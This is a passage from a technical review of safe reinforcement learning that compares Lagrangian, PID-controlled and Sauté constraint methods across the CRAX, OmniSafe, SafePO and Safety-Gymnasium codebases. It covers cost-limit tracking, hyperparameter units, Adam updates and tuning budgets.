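Spoor and colleagues attribute the gain to the order in which the agent learns. The adaptive multiplier starts near zero, so the agent first pursues reward and then corrects its behaviour, whereas a fixed λ* makes it cautious from the beginning. If that order generally helps, training without a constraint and adding one later should help too. Tomilin and colleagues tried this on the hardest level of several CRAX tasks, using ordinary PPO for the first half of the training steps and a safe method for the second. It helped on Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot must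 step around hazard zones, but not on Point Goal. On Reacher Reach, a robot-arm task, every method except FOCOPS ended above the cost limit. This switch is more abrupt than a gradually rising multiplier, so the test does not refute the explanation, but learning the task before the constraint evidently does not always help.

### Moving the cost limit

The gradient rule also worked at other cost limits. Spoor and colleagues trained it on the same four tasks at limits of 10, 25, 50, 100, 150 and 200, again with ten seeds, and the cost approached the limit in every case. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 15, 25 and 35 and report that it adapted on all CRAX tasks. In the small racing experiment by Tetteh and Fleming, however, the cost stayed above every limit.

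The two larger studies differ on how a tighter limit affects return. Spoor and colleagues found that return and cost trade off at a nearly constant rate. Tomilin and colleagues found that lowering the limit by ten reduced return much more than raising the limit by ten increased it. In the model above, the first result corresponds to a small k and the second to a large k. Moving the limit from 35 to 15 changes the right multiplier by 20k, which is 0.4 for k = 0.02 and 0.04 for k = 0.002. A multiplier tuned at one limit is therefore close to right for another only on tasks with a small k, where small errors in λ have the largest effect on cost.

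How much of the cost limit an agent uses also depends on the method that updates the policy, so the multiplier rule alone does not guarantee accurate tracking of the limit. Tomilin and colleagues added a multiplier to SAC, which reuses stored experience, and compared it with PPO-Lagrangian on four tasks. SAC-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit on all four. On Point Goal and a velocity task with the four-legged Ant, its costs were only 5.4 and 0.4, while PPO-Lagrangian used most of the limit and earned more reward. On Humanoid Height, SAC-Lagrangian had the higher return, 4,988 against 2,719.

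### A PID controller that barely uses its proportional term

Spoor and colleagues then compared the gradient rule with a PID controller over longer training runs, with six seeds each. They tried only one PID configuration, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0. The table gives the best return reached while the cost was below 25, and the share of time steps in which the cost exceeded the limit after first reaching it.

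| Task | Best return, gradient | Violations, gradient | Best return, PID | Violations, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | limit never reached | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

PID control did better on Circle and Push, slightly worse on Button, and failed on Goal. Neither measure is ideal for ranking the two rules. The best return in a run favours a method that fluctuates, because more swings mean more chances of a high value. The violation share penalises a method for tracking the limit closely. If the true cost is exactly at the limit of 25 and the noise is symmetrical, half of all measurements will exceed the limit, so the gradient rule's 44.7% and 47.3% are close to what successful tracking would produce. The table gives no spread between seeds, so the difference between the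 two percentages for Button could easily be due to chance.

The controller probably failed on Goal because its integral gain, K_I = 0.0001, raises λ too slowly. The grid of fixed multipliers for this task is densest between 4 and 7.5, which suggests that λ* lies in that range. If the cost stays 30 above the limit, the published formula raises λ by 0.003 per update, so λ takes about 1,700 updates to reach 5. At one update per 20,000 steps, that is 33 million steps. The gradient rule, with η = 0.035, would reach 5 in five updates. Button needs an even larger λ*, yet the controller did reach the cost limit there, which could happen if early violations on Button are much larger.

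The proportional term has almost no effect in this configuration. A violation of 30 adds 0.003 to λ, whereas the smallest nonzero K_P in the 2020 sweep, 0.25, would add 7.5 if the two codebases measure cost in the same units. When K_P equals K_I, the PID formula reduces to K_I(I + Δ), where I is the accumulated violation and Δ the latest one. This is an integral controller that counts the latest violation twice, so the experiment mainly compares two integral gains, one 350 times as large as the other.

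The smoother multiplier curves that Spoor and colleagues observed under PID control may be due to the smaller gain rather than to PID control itself. A multiplier with a gain 350 times smaller will usually move more smoothly whatever else the controller does. Running the gradient rule with η = 0.0001 would separate the two explanations.

### The October and March versions

Spoor and colleagues released that paper in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 under the title *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The later version uses eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks instead of four, with two cost limits per task and ten seeds. Of its 2,480 training runs, 2,000 use fixed multipliers, with 25 values tested per task. It again tests only one PID configuration, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001, and neither update rule consistently performs better.

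PID control again fails most on the Goal task. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, the average cost over the last 5% of training was 27.5 under PID and 9.1 under the gradient rule. Seed noise is unlikely to explain this gap. If the standard deviation between runs were 7, about what the same paper reports for PointCircle1, the gap would be almost six standard errors, and if it were 14, nearly three. A tighter limit requires a larger multiplier, so an integral gain that raised the multiplier too slowly for a limit of 25 would probably also be too slow for 10.

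The slow controller may also explain why returns on PointCircle1 varied about a tenth as much between seeds under PID as under the gradient rule. Circle has the smallest λ* of the four original tasks, so a slow multiplier can reach it in time, and a slow multiplier also reacts less to chance events early in a run. The lower variation would then come from using a small gain on an easy task, with no contribution from proportional control.

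The October version states that PID control is "highly sensitive to hyperparameter choices". A single configuration cannot show this, because measuring sensitivity requires comparing results across configurations. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their discussion and leave a systematic study to future work. Both versions do establish that users cannot rely on a PID controller with arbitrary small gains to work on every task.

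The 2020 claim was about violations during training, while the main results in the March version describe the end of training. The new experiments also use much weaker proportional control, with a K_P 2,500 to 10,000 times smaller than the nonzero values in the 2020 sweep, and their K_I is at the bottom of the original range. These runs therefore do not contradict the finding that substantial proportional control widens the good range of K_I, but they do count against the stronger reading that "robust" means tuning is unnecessary.

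### CRAX: similar endings, different routes

Tomilin and colleagues used a strong proportional term, with gains K_P = 10, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01. For ordinary PPO-Lagrangian, they used a multiplier learning rate of 3. These numbers apply to cost per time step, so they are not directly comparable with those of Stooke and colleagues.

Across the 24 combinations of task and difficulty level in the main results, PPO-Lagrangian had the higher return in 12 and the PID version in 11, with one tie. PPO-Lagrangian led on six of the eight tasks at Level 1 but on only two at Level 3. A researcher who tested only one level could therefore have reported an advantage for either method, depending on the level.

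Feasibility seems to separate them more clearly. At Level 2, PPO-Lagrangian was feasible on all eight tasks and the PID version on only four.

| Level 2 task | Return, PPO-Lagrangian | Cost | Return, PID | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 16.7 | 7.3 | 25.6 | 25.3 |
| Point Push | 10.9 | 24.4 | 7.4 | 25.2 |
| Point Circle | 64.5 | 24.2 | 68.9 | 26.5 |
| Reacher Reach | 66.6 | 24.9 | 129.9 | 26.1 |
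| Walker Pathway | 6,823 | 20.0 | 4,186 | 13.3 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 1,594 | 13.9 | 1,259 | 9.0 |
| Humanoid Height | 1,703 | 5.5 | 1,087 | 5.4 |
| Spider Lift | 4.9 | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.7 |

The four infeasible PID results exceed the limit by between 0.2 and 1.5, so with a tolerance of two units, the PID version would be feasible on every task. On Reacher Reach, it earned almost twice the return of PPO-Lagrangian at a cost 1.2 higher, yet the strict ranking rule of Ray and colleagues would put it second. The gap between 100% and 50% therefore comes mostly from the cut-off. Preferring PPO-Lagrangian would be reasonable if the limit is hard, but in that case a mean of 24.9 over ten seeds is also weak evidence of meeting it.

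Tomilin and colleagues describe the gap between PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version at convergence as small. This fairly summarizes the wins and losses, but the gap varies widely between tasks. On Walker Pathway at Level 1, PPO-Lagrangian earned 8,974 and the PID version 4,633. If both had a standard deviation of 42% of the mean, as the ten-seed intervals for this task imply, the difference would be about 3.2 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance.

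The Walker Pathway result is also puzzling because no method exceeds the episodic limit there. A multiplier that starts at zero should stay near zero, so both methods should behave like ordinary PPO, which earned 8,262. One possible reason is that CRAX updates the multiplier by comparing the cost per step with 25 divided by the full episode length, 2,000 steps for this task. An episode that ends in a fall after 200 steps with a cost of 5 is far inside the limit of 25, but its cost per step is 0.025, twice the bound of 0.0125. The multiplier could then rise early in training, and a strong proportional term would react more sharply.

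The training curves support the original PID claim more directly. Tomilin and colleagues measured cumulative violation, the average amount by which the cost exceeds the limit over training, as a fraction of the limit. Stooke and colleagues used the same quantity without that scaling. At Level 1, the PID version had a lower cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit. It learned slightly more slowly, averaging 0.48 compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian on a scale where 1 would mean earning the best final return from the start.

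Violations occurred on at least three of the eight tasks (Humanoid Velocity, Point Push and Point Circle) and at most six, since no method exceeded the limit on Humanoid Height or Walker Pathway. A two-sided sign test gives p = 0.25 if three tasks agree and 0.03 if six do. Adding the four tasks from the 2020 paper makes at least seven, all in the same direction, which gives p = 0.016 or less. Because the tasks, simulator and implementation are new, this is the best available evidence that proportional control reduces violations during training. Each method was tested with only one set of gains, so the results don't show how wide the range of good gains is.

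### The sweep of safety settings

Tomilin and colleagues tested sensitivity to the gains themselves by varying one safety-specific setting at a time on three Level 1 tasks, with three seeds and 500 million steps per run. Each cell of the table gives the mean return, with the mean cost in brackets.

| Method and setting | Value | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, multiplier learning rate | 3 | 34.5 (24.5) | 32.1 (25.2) | 56.8 (24.0) |
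| | 10 | 34.4 (24.9) | 39.4 (25.1) | 50.7 (22.3) |
| | 30 | 34.1 (25.0) | 23.7 (24.9) | 40.6 (28.3) |
| PID, K_P | 1 | 34.8 (28.3) | 37.4 (23.5) | 81.2 (25.4) |
| | 10 | 34.6 (25.1) | 20.8 (25.2) | 67.9 (24.2) |
| | 30 | 34.2 (25.1) | 30.1 (25.9) | 40.5 (23.2) |

Mean cost mostly stayed near the limit of 25. Including the two other values of K_I, the sweep covers 24 combinations of setting and task, and mean cost was between 22.3 and 25.9 in 22 of them. It was 28.3 in the other two, PPO-Lagrangian at the highest learning rate on Reacher Reach and the PID version at the lowest K_P on Point Goal. Nine of the 24 means exceed the limit, most by a few tenths. If a mean cost up to one unit over the limit is acceptable, the robustness claim holds for cost in 22 of the 24 cases, though the means are noisy because each comes from three seeds.

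Return on Point Goal stayed almost constant as the learning rate varied tenfold and K_P thirtyfold. On Reacher Reach, it fell steadily as either setting rose, and it halved between K_P = 1 and K_P = 30. If runs differ by 18% of the mean, the average spread across CRAX tasks, that drop is too large to be due to chance. If they differ by 42%, as on the hardest tasks, three seeds are too few to confirm it. Returns on Point Push rise and fall without a clear pattern, so they don't show whether the settings matter there.

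The results for K_I may be flat because the code limits its influence. The CRAX settings include an "integral clip" of 1.0. If this caps the accumulated violation, the integral term can add at most K_I to the multiplier, or 0.1 at the highest value in the sweep. K_I would then have little effect, and a version without the cap might be much more sensitive to it. The persistent violation at K_P = 1 on Point Goal fits this explanation, since the integral term is mainly meant to remove such violations.

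### Sauté's single extra parameter

CRAX also tests a robustness claim for a method without a multiplier. Sootla and colleagues designed Sauté so that it could be added to any reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent observes what remains of the cost limit, and once nothing remains, a fixed penalty replaces the reward. If z is the remaining share and l the cost of the current step, the update is

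z ← (z − l/d)/γ, starting from z = 1,

where γ is a discount factor. Sootla and colleagues describe the size of the penalty as the only parameter that Sauté adds to the underlying algorithm. On the double pendulum, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of unsafe episodes, while values of 10,000 and above produced additional outliers. They judged the numerical differences between settings to be small. They kept γ at 1 in every experiment.

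Tomilin and colleagues used a base setting of γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1, and Sauté was feasible on only 38%, 25% and 12% of tasks at the three levels. On Point Goal its cost was 94.0, close to the 100.4 of ordinary PPO. The update formula shows how this could happen. At γ = 0.99, the remaining share z grows by about 1% per step. If the limit is 25, an agent that incurs a cost of 0.25 at every step uses 1% of the limit each time, so z stays at 1, because (1 − 0.01)/0.99 = 1. Over 1,000 steps the agent accumulates a cost of 250 and never triggers the penalty.

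At γ = 0.999, the same calculation gives an allowed steady cost of 25 per episode, which matches the limit. But the agents became so cautious that cost fell to 0.2 and return to −0.6. At γ = 0.99, raising the penalty from 1 to 20 also lowered return, from 34.6 to −11.2, and reduced cost from 93.6 to 12.2. Tomilin and colleagues call Sauté the most sensitive method in their study.

The independent tests did not include γ = 1, the value used in every run of the original sweep, so the original results may be perfectly reproducible. But the claim of a single extra parameter depended on fixing γ at that value, where it has no effect, and the sweep could not show users how other values would affect the results.

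### How each claim fared

| Claim | What the later test changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CPO outranks primal-dual methods (2017 paper) | Ray and colleagues: 18 Safety Gym environments | Did not hold; Lagrangian baselines matched or beat CPO |
| PID control reduces violations during training (Stooke and colleagues) | Tomilin and colleagues: new tasks, simulator and code, strong proportional term | Held on every Level 1 task where either method violated |
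| The same | Spoor and colleagues: K_P and K_I both 0.0001 | Mixed, but the proportional term was almost inactive |
| Proportional control widens the good range of K_I (Stooke and colleagues) | No independent test repeated the sweep with and without K_P | Still open |
| PID control gives a better final policy (a common reading of the 2020 paper) | Sootla and colleagues: TRPO on other tasks; Tomilin and colleagues: 24 task and level combinations | No consistent advantage |
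| A Lagrangian multiplier finds the limit without retuning | Spoor and colleagues: six limits on four tasks; Tomilin and colleagues: three limits on the CRAX tasks | Held for cost in both studies; failed in the small racing experiment by Tetteh and Fleming |
| Sauté adds one parameter, with modest sensitivity (Sootla and colleagues) | Tomilin and colleagues: discount below 1, smaller penalties, new tasks | Did not hold |

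## The same algorithm in different codebases

"PPO-Lagrangian" and "PID Lagrangian" each refer to a family of programs that share an update rule on paper but differ in how they measure cost, how they change the multiplier λ, and how λ enters the policy update. For example, the proportional gain K_P was 10 in the CRAX experiments, 0.25 or 1 in the 2020 sweep, and 0.0001 in the independent test where PID control failed on the Goal task. Comparing these values directly is misleading because the programs measure cost in different units.

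### The programs and their settings

OpenAI released the oldest program, safety-starter-agents, with Safety Gym in 2019. It depends on version 1 of the TensorFlow library, and Ji and colleagues report in the OmniSafe paper that nobody has updated it since. For the 2020 PID paper, Stooke and colleagues wrote their own code on top of rlpyt, a reinforcement learning library. SafePO and OmniSafe followed, and Tomilin and colleagues rewrote the algorithms again for CRAX. The table compares PPO-Lagrangian in four of these programs, using the papers, SafePO's documentation, and OmniSafe's guide and source code. An advantage is an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the policy's average.

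| | 2020 PID code | SafePO | OmniSafe | CRAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost that drives λ | episodic, with costs scaled by 1/10 | episodic | episodic | per step, compared with d/T |
| Multiplier update | plain gradient, rate K_I | Adam, rate 0.035 | optimiser and rate configurable | rate 3 |
| Starting λ | 0 | 0.001 | configurable | 0 |
| Objective divided by 1 + λ | yes | yes | yes | not listed |
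| Observations normalised | yes | yes | configurable | yes |
| Advantages normalised | not listed | not listed | configurable, separately for reward and cost | yes |
| Policy network | two layers, then a recurrent layer with memory | 64 units per layer, 256 for Doggo and Ant | two layers of 64 units | four layers of 32 units |
| PPO clip range | 0.1 | 0.2 | configurable | 0.3 |

According to SourcePulse's summary of the repository, *safety-starter-agents by openai*, OpenAI's PPO leaves out observation and reward normalisation. The SafePO team found that normalising observations consistently improved results, while normalising rewards did not, particularly on the Hopper and Walker2d velocity tasks. The 2019 and SafePO versions of PPO-Lagrangian would therefore probably score differently on the same task even with identical multipliers.

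The clip range, in the last row of the table, limits how far one PPO update can change the policy and has nothing to do with safety. Tomilin and colleagues tested all three of the table's values in CRAX, with three seeds and 300 million steps per run. On Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 81.2 at 0.1, 74.7 at 0.2 and 25.3 at 0.3, with the cost close to 25 each time. A detail outside the named method can affect results more than the choice of method, as Engstrom and colleagues found for unconstrained PPO.

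Implementations with the same name can also use different multiplier rules. In FSRL, another library for safe reinforcement learning, the base class for Lagrangian methods has default PID gains of 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1. Its PPO-Lagrangian is thus a PID method unless the user sets the first and last gains to zero. A paper that uses it as the "plain Lagrangian" baseline would be comparing against a different algorithm from SafePO's.

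### Converting between steps and episodes

Take episodes of T = 1,000 steps, a cost limit of d = 25 and an agent whose average episodic cost is 40. A program that works with episodic cost sees a violation of 40 − 25 = 15. CRAX compares the cost per step with d/T, so it sees 0.040 − 0.025 = 0.015. If both apply the plain gradient rule, they change λ by the same amount when

η_episode = η_step / T.

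CRAX's learning rate of 3 therefore corresponds to 0.003 per unit of episodic cost, and the range of 3 to 30 in its sweep corresponds to 0.003 to 0.03. A user who copied the value 3 into an episode-based program would raise λ by 45 in one update, whereas CRAX would raise it by 0.045. The user would see no sign of this problem in the sweep, because 3 is well inside the range that looked safe.

PID gains need the same conversion. The settings published with Safety-Gymnasium give K_P = 0.10, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01, while CRAX uses 10, 0.01 and 0.01. At T = 1,000, the integral gain in CRAX is a thousand times weaker despite having the same nominal value, and the proportional gain is ten times weaker even though its nominal value is a hundred times larger.

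The settings in the 2020 code also include a cost scaling of 1/10. If the scaling affects only the cost that the controller receives, K_P = 1 acts like 0.1. If the policy objective also uses the scaled cost, each unit of λ also penalises the policy a tenth as much, so K_P = 1 acts like 0.01. Normalising the cost advantages would cancel this second reduction.

| Settings | K_P | K_I | K_P per unit of episodic cost, T = 1,000 | K_P / K_I |
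|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAX | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 2020 code, one setting from the sweep | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Independent test on Goal | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

After conversion, the first three proportional gains are within a factor of ten of one another instead of a hundred. The fourth is still far smaller, and even with the larger correction it is only 1/25 of the smallest nonzero K_P in the 2020 sweep.

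The ratio in the last column is the number of updates a constant violation must last before the integral term equals the proportional term. It does not depend on the unit of cost, because both gains multiply the same violation. By this measure, CRAX's controller is strongly proportional, like the 2020 setting in the table, even though its K_P itself is modest. The Safety-Gymnasium controller behaves mostly like an integrator once a violation has lasted more than ten updates.

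The conversion depends on episode length, which varies by task. CRAX episodes last 200 steps on Reacher Reach, 1,000 on Point Goal and 2,000 on Point Push. In episodic units, its learning-rate sweep ran from 0.015 to 0.15 on Reacher Reach and from 0.0015 to 0.015 on Point Push, so the two ranges overlap only at 0.015. Return fell steadily as the learning rate rose on Reacher Reach, the task with the highest converted rates. The conversion may explain part of that sensitivity, although the tasks also differ in their rewards and hazards.

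Neither cost per step nor cost per episode is the correct unit. A fixed limit of 25 per episode allows a cost of 0.125 per step in a 200-step episode and 0.0125 in a 2,000-step episode, so tasks with the same limit differ in strictness. But the claim that one learning rate works on every task means something different in each unit. A rate that stays constant across the CRAX tasks in CRAX would vary tenfold across them in a program that measures cost per episode.

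A learning rate also applies per update, and programs differ in how often they update. The 2020 code updated λ every 13,312 simulation steps. The benchmark script in the OmniSafe library's documentation page *On-Policy Algorithms* uses an interval of 20,000 steps for runs of ten million steps, with 2,048 suggested for runs of one million. Both give about 500 updates per run. But with 1,000-step episodes, the longer interval contains 20 episodes and the shorter one about two, so a cost estimate based only on episodes since the last update would be about three times as noisy in the short runs.

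OmniSafe's source code updates the multiplier λ using the cost from the logger, which records results and has a setting for how many episodes to average over. If that setting applies to cost as well as reward, a logging option that few researchers would consider a hyperparameter also smooths the signal that controls λ. With 20 episodes per update, a 100-episode window would span five updates.

### What Adam changes

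SafePO updates λ with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. For a multiplier, the gradient is the violation Δ. With Adam's usual constants, the update is

- m ← 0.9m + 0.1Δ
- v ← 0.999v + 0.001Δ²
- λ ← max(0, λ + 0.035 · m̂/√v̂)

where m̂ and v̂ are m and v with a correction for starting at zero. (A tiny constant in the denominator, which prevents division by zero, makes no difference here.) If the violation is constant and positive, m̂ = Δ and √v̂ = Δ, so λ rises by 0.035 however large the violation is.

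SafePO's example has an episodic cost of 50 and a limit of 25. At a learning rate of 0.035, a plain gradient step would raise λ by 0.875, while Adam's first step raises it by 0.035. Measuring cost per step would shrink the violation from 25 to 0.025 and the plain step to 0.000875, but it would not change Adam's step. After a switch from episodic to per-step cost, the plain rule's learning rate must therefore be multiplied by T, the episode length, to keep the step the same size, while Adam's rate can stay as it is. No fixed factor converts an Adam rate into a plain one, because the ratio between the two steps depends on the violation.

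Adam's step also depends on the history of the run. Suppose violations average 50 for the first 100 updates and then fall to 5. Forty updates after the fall, each step is about 0.005. If the violation had been 5 from the start, each step would be 0.035, seven times as large. Two seeds with the same current cost can therefore respond to it at very different speeds because one had larger violations earlier.

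Momentum, the averaging in m, delays λ's response to changes in cost. If the cost has been 25 above the limit for a long time and then settles at 5 below it, m stays positive and λ keeps rising for another 17 updates. The opposite case is worse for safety. After a long period at 20 below the limit, λ is at zero and m is at −20. If the cost then jumps to 10 above the limit, λ does not begin to rise until the eleventh update.

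These delays affect how to interpret a comparison with PID control. Stooke and colleagues compared proportional control with a plain integrator. SafePO's baseline is an integrator with Adam, which adds lag but makes step sizes more even. On balance, Adam could increase or reduce overshoot, so an advantage for PID control in one setup does not confirm or contradict an advantage in the other.

The gradient rule in the failed Goal experiment had the same learning rate and starting value as SafePO. If it also used Adam, λ would have needed about 140 updates, rather than the five needed without Adam, to reach 5 under a steady violation of 30. The PID controller, at about 1,700 updates, would still have been too slow, but it would have taken about 12 times as many updates as the gradient rule instead of 350 times as many.

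### How λ enters the policy update

Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ because a large λ can otherwise cause destabilising changes in the policy. SafePO and OmniSafe do the same. At λ = 3, the division gives the reward a weight of 0.25 and the cost a weight of 0.75. Without it, the weights are 1 and 3, so the preferred policy is the same but the combined gradient is four times as large. If a program normalises the combined advantages afterwards, the division has no effect because the common factor cancels.

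Normalising reward and cost advantages separately means that a fixed λ no longer sets a fixed penalty. FSRL can divide the reward advantages in each batch by their standard deviation, σ_r, and the cost advantages by theirs, σ_c. A multiplier λ then imposes a penalty of λσ_r/σ_c in the original units. With λ = 1, σ_r = 2 and σ_c = 0.5, the penalty is 4. If the agent learns to avoid most hazards and σ_c falls to 0.1, the same λ imposes a penalty of 20. However, scaling every reward by a constant no longer affects the right λ.

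CRAX multiplies rewards by 0.1. According to the scaling argument of Stooke and colleagues, this makes a given gain ten times as strong, unless normalising the advantages cancels the factor. Moving a setting from one codebase to another therefore requires checking the reward scale and advantage normalisation as well as converting the unit of cost.

PID implementations also differ in where the integral starts and whether the proportional term is smoothed. OmniSafe starts the integral at the chosen initial multiplier, and the 2020 code starts it at zero. In the 2020 code, the proportional term responds to a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value at each update, so the average reflects 5% of a sudden jump in cost at the first update and 40% after ten. CRAX lists smoothing only for the derivative term, so its proportional term apparently reacts at once. The same K_P, even in the same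 units, would then act much faster in CRAX than in the 2020 code.

### Errors in documentation and the record of bugs

The comments in OmniSafe's PID code describe a rule that adds the proportional, integral and derivative terms to the previous λ at every update. The code instead computes λ afresh from the three terms, as Stooke and colleagues do. With a constant violation of 15 and K_P = 0.1, the proportional part of λ settles at 1.5 in the code. Under the rule in the comments, it would grow by 1.5 at every update (with a learning rate of 1) and reach 15 after ten updates. Someone who reimplemented the method from the comments would turn the proportional term into a second integrator and lose the damping it is meant to provide.

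OmniSafe's guide has a similar problem. It puts the multiplier update after the policy updates, but the source code updates the multiplier first. This changes the timing by one update, which is probably minor in a run of 500 updates. The guide also gives the plain gradient formula, but users can choose the optimiser, and the formula would be wrong for Adam.

Users also report bugs in issue trackers. Of the first five reports in Ecosyste.ms' *openai/safety-starter-agents issues and pull requests*, three are about installation (a missing library, support for Windows and an environment file), one is a question about resuming from a checkpoint, and one is a recommendation to use OmniSafe instead. None concerns the multiplier. This is weak evidence that the multiplier code is correct, because a multiplier that responds too slowly just looks like a poor result, whereas an installation failure is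 obvious.

### OmniSafe against two other libraries

Ji and colleagues checked OmniSafe's unconstrained algorithms against Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, two widely used reinforcement learning libraries. The table gives the returns for PPO on six velocity tasks, with cost ignored.

| Task | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 ± 658 | 2,607 ± 1,416 | 1,781 ± 781 |
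| HalfCheetah | 3,507 ± 1,564 | 6,299 ± 1,692 | 5,075 ± 2,225 |
| Hopper | 2,680 ± 922 | 1,835 ± 862 | 839 ± 351 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 ± 608 | 677 ± 190 | 763 ± 170 |
| Swimmer | 113 ± 20 | 38 ± 9 | 274 ± 88 |
| Walker2d | 3,806 ± 1,547 | 3,748 ± 1,833 | 3,304 ± 706 |

Ji and colleagues write that the check gave them confidence in the reliability of OmniSafe's algorithms. The check shows that OmniSafe's PPO learns and that it has the highest return on four of the six tasks. But PPO returns differ between libraries, with the highest 1.8 times the lowest on HalfCheetah, 3.2 times on Hopper and 7.2 times on Swimmer. With TRPO, Stable-Baselines3 has the highest return on four tasks and OmniSafe on two.

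The ± values are standard deviations over ten evaluation iterations that cover several seeds, so the number of separate training runs is unclear. Some of the gaps may also reflect how fast each implementation learns. On the documentation page, OmniSafe's PPO scores 1,106 on Humanoid in this comparison and 9,116 in another table after ten million steps. None of these runs used a Lagrange multiplier, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about PPO-Lagrangian or PID control.

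### Safe algorithms in OmniSafe and CRAX

The documentation page also has results for OmniSafe's safe algorithms on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, after ten million steps and with a limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than the PID version on 12 of them (two-sided sign test, p = 0.01), and each method was feasible on eight. In CRAX, by contrast, the two methods had almost the same return.

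Other methods show larger reversals. P3O ranked first most often in CRAX, but on all eight navigation tasks in OmniSafe it exceeded the cost limit and earned returns between −2.1 and 1.6. Sauté was feasible on at most 38% of the tasks at any level of CRAX, but in OmniSafe it was feasible on 12 of the 14 tasks, more than either Lagrangian method. On Humanoid Velocity, its cost was 17.1 in OmniSafe and 480.5 at the easiest level of CRAX.

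The code is only one possible cause, because CRAX also has harder navigation tasks and trains for 50 times as many steps. For Sauté, the most likely explanation is different values of its discount and penalty, since its results in the CRAX sweep depended strongly on both. Its poor results in CRAX therefore don't mean that Sauté cannot keep within a cost limit.

### A direct comparison on Ant Velocity

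The most relevant check is Tomilin and colleagues' comparison of PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX and OmniSafe. They chose Ant Velocity because both suites use the same robot model and speed threshold of 2.62 metres per second. They trained ten seeds in each suite for two million steps with a cost limit of 25. They ran OmniSafe with its default configuration, but for CRAX they turned off reward scaling and fixed the episode length at 1,000 steps.

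Both programs reached a return close to 3,000, with the cost oscillating around 25. CRAX levelled off after about 1.0 million steps and OmniSafe after about 1.9 million, and CRAX overshot the limit less. Returns started at about −10 in CRAX and −175 in OmniSafe. CRAX keeps actions within bounds from the start, while OmniSafe samples unbounded actions, which incur a large control penalty before the simulator clips them. The programs also differ in network size, optimiser defaults and how their simulators resolve contacts, so the check does not show that the multiplier caused the difference in overshoot.

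Tomilin and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check, and it works well as one because a serious error in either multiplier, such as a wrong sign or a missing factor of T, would probably have kept the cost away from 25. The two programs also produced similar results without matched multiplier settings, which suggests that the final result on this task does not depend on a precise learning rate.

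The check covers little of the benchmark, however. Two million steps are 0.4% of a normal CRAX run, and velocity tasks don't have the random hazard layouts where Ji and colleagues saw the strongest oscillations. Agreement at two million steps may not last, either. After ten million steps, OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian has an average cost of 12.1 on this task, less than half the limit. The program that passed the check also differed slightly from the one behind the CRAX results, because its reward scaling was turned off, which may have changed the strength of the multiplier.

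### Changes in the benchmarks

Differences between versions of a benchmark can look like differences between algorithms. Because Safety-Gymnasium changed the physics of the Point and Car robots, a PointGoal1 score from the 2020 paper and one from OmniSafe come from different tasks. Safety-Gymnasium task names also include a version number, which must match for scores to be comparable. OmniSafe's results use version 0 of the navigation tasks and version 1 of the velocity tasks.

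Dividing by an unconstrained agent's return does not solve the problem. On the first level of Point Goal, ordinary PPO has a return of 25.4 and a cost of 55.7 in OmniSafe, and a return of 36.6 and a cost of 100.4 in CRAX. PPO-Lagrangian keeps 51% of that return in OmniSafe and 94% in CRAX. The CRAX agents had 50 times as much training in a different arena, so the higher percentage doesn't show that its implementation is better.

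### A sweep across codebases

To find out whether a robustness claim holds for an algorithm or only for one implementation, researchers would have to repeat the hyperparameter sweep in several implementations on the same task. The approach that needs the least compute is to build the differences into one fast codebase as switches. Three switches would give eight versions: plain or Adam updates, division by 1 + λ on or off, and separate advantage normalisation on or off. Testing each version with five learning rates and ten seeds would take 400 runs per task. A full run of ordinary PPO on Reacher Reach in CRAX takes 13 minutes, so at that speed the experiment would take less than four days on one graphics processor. A smaller sweep on Ant Velocity in OmniSafe could then test whether the switches reproduce the original program's behaviour.

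For each version, the researchers would record which learning rates keep the mean cost within a tolerance of the limit and the return close to its best value. If this range has the same width in every version and only its position changes, the wide range is a property of the algorithm, and users need a way to convert learning rates between versions. If the range becomes much narrower when one implementation detail changes, the robustness depends on that detail, and papers that omit it leave out a condition of their claim.

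Ten seeds would be enough on only some tasks. The 90% interval for the difference between two settings would have a half-width of about 5% of the mean return on Point Goal but about 33% on Point Push, where a loss of a quarter of the return could go unnoticed.

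## Tuning budgets and retuning for each task

The tuning budget is the number of configurations and runs used to choose hyperparameters before the reported runs. It can determine which method looks better and which looks robust. For example, changing the PPO clip range, which has nothing to do with safety, affected PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Push far more than switching to a PID multiplier did.

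### How unequal tuning creates or hides robustness

Suppose a team renames PPO-Lagrangian, changes nothing else, and tunes the clip range on Point Push. Based on the CRAX sweep by Tomilin and colleagues, the renamed method would score 81.2 at a clip range of 0.1, while a baseline left at the default of 0.3 would score 25.3. The team could report a threefold improvement and call the method robust, because it would still beat the baseline with 74.7 at a clip range of 0.2. Both conclusions would result from the baseline's poor setting.

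Retuning for each task can also hide a lack of robustness. Suppose one method needs a multiplier learning rate of 0.01 on one task and 1 on another, while a second method works at 0.1 on both. If researchers choose the best rate for each method on each task and report only the resulting scores, the two methods may look equally good. Someone with a third task would have a much harder time finding a good rate for the first method, but the results table would not show this.

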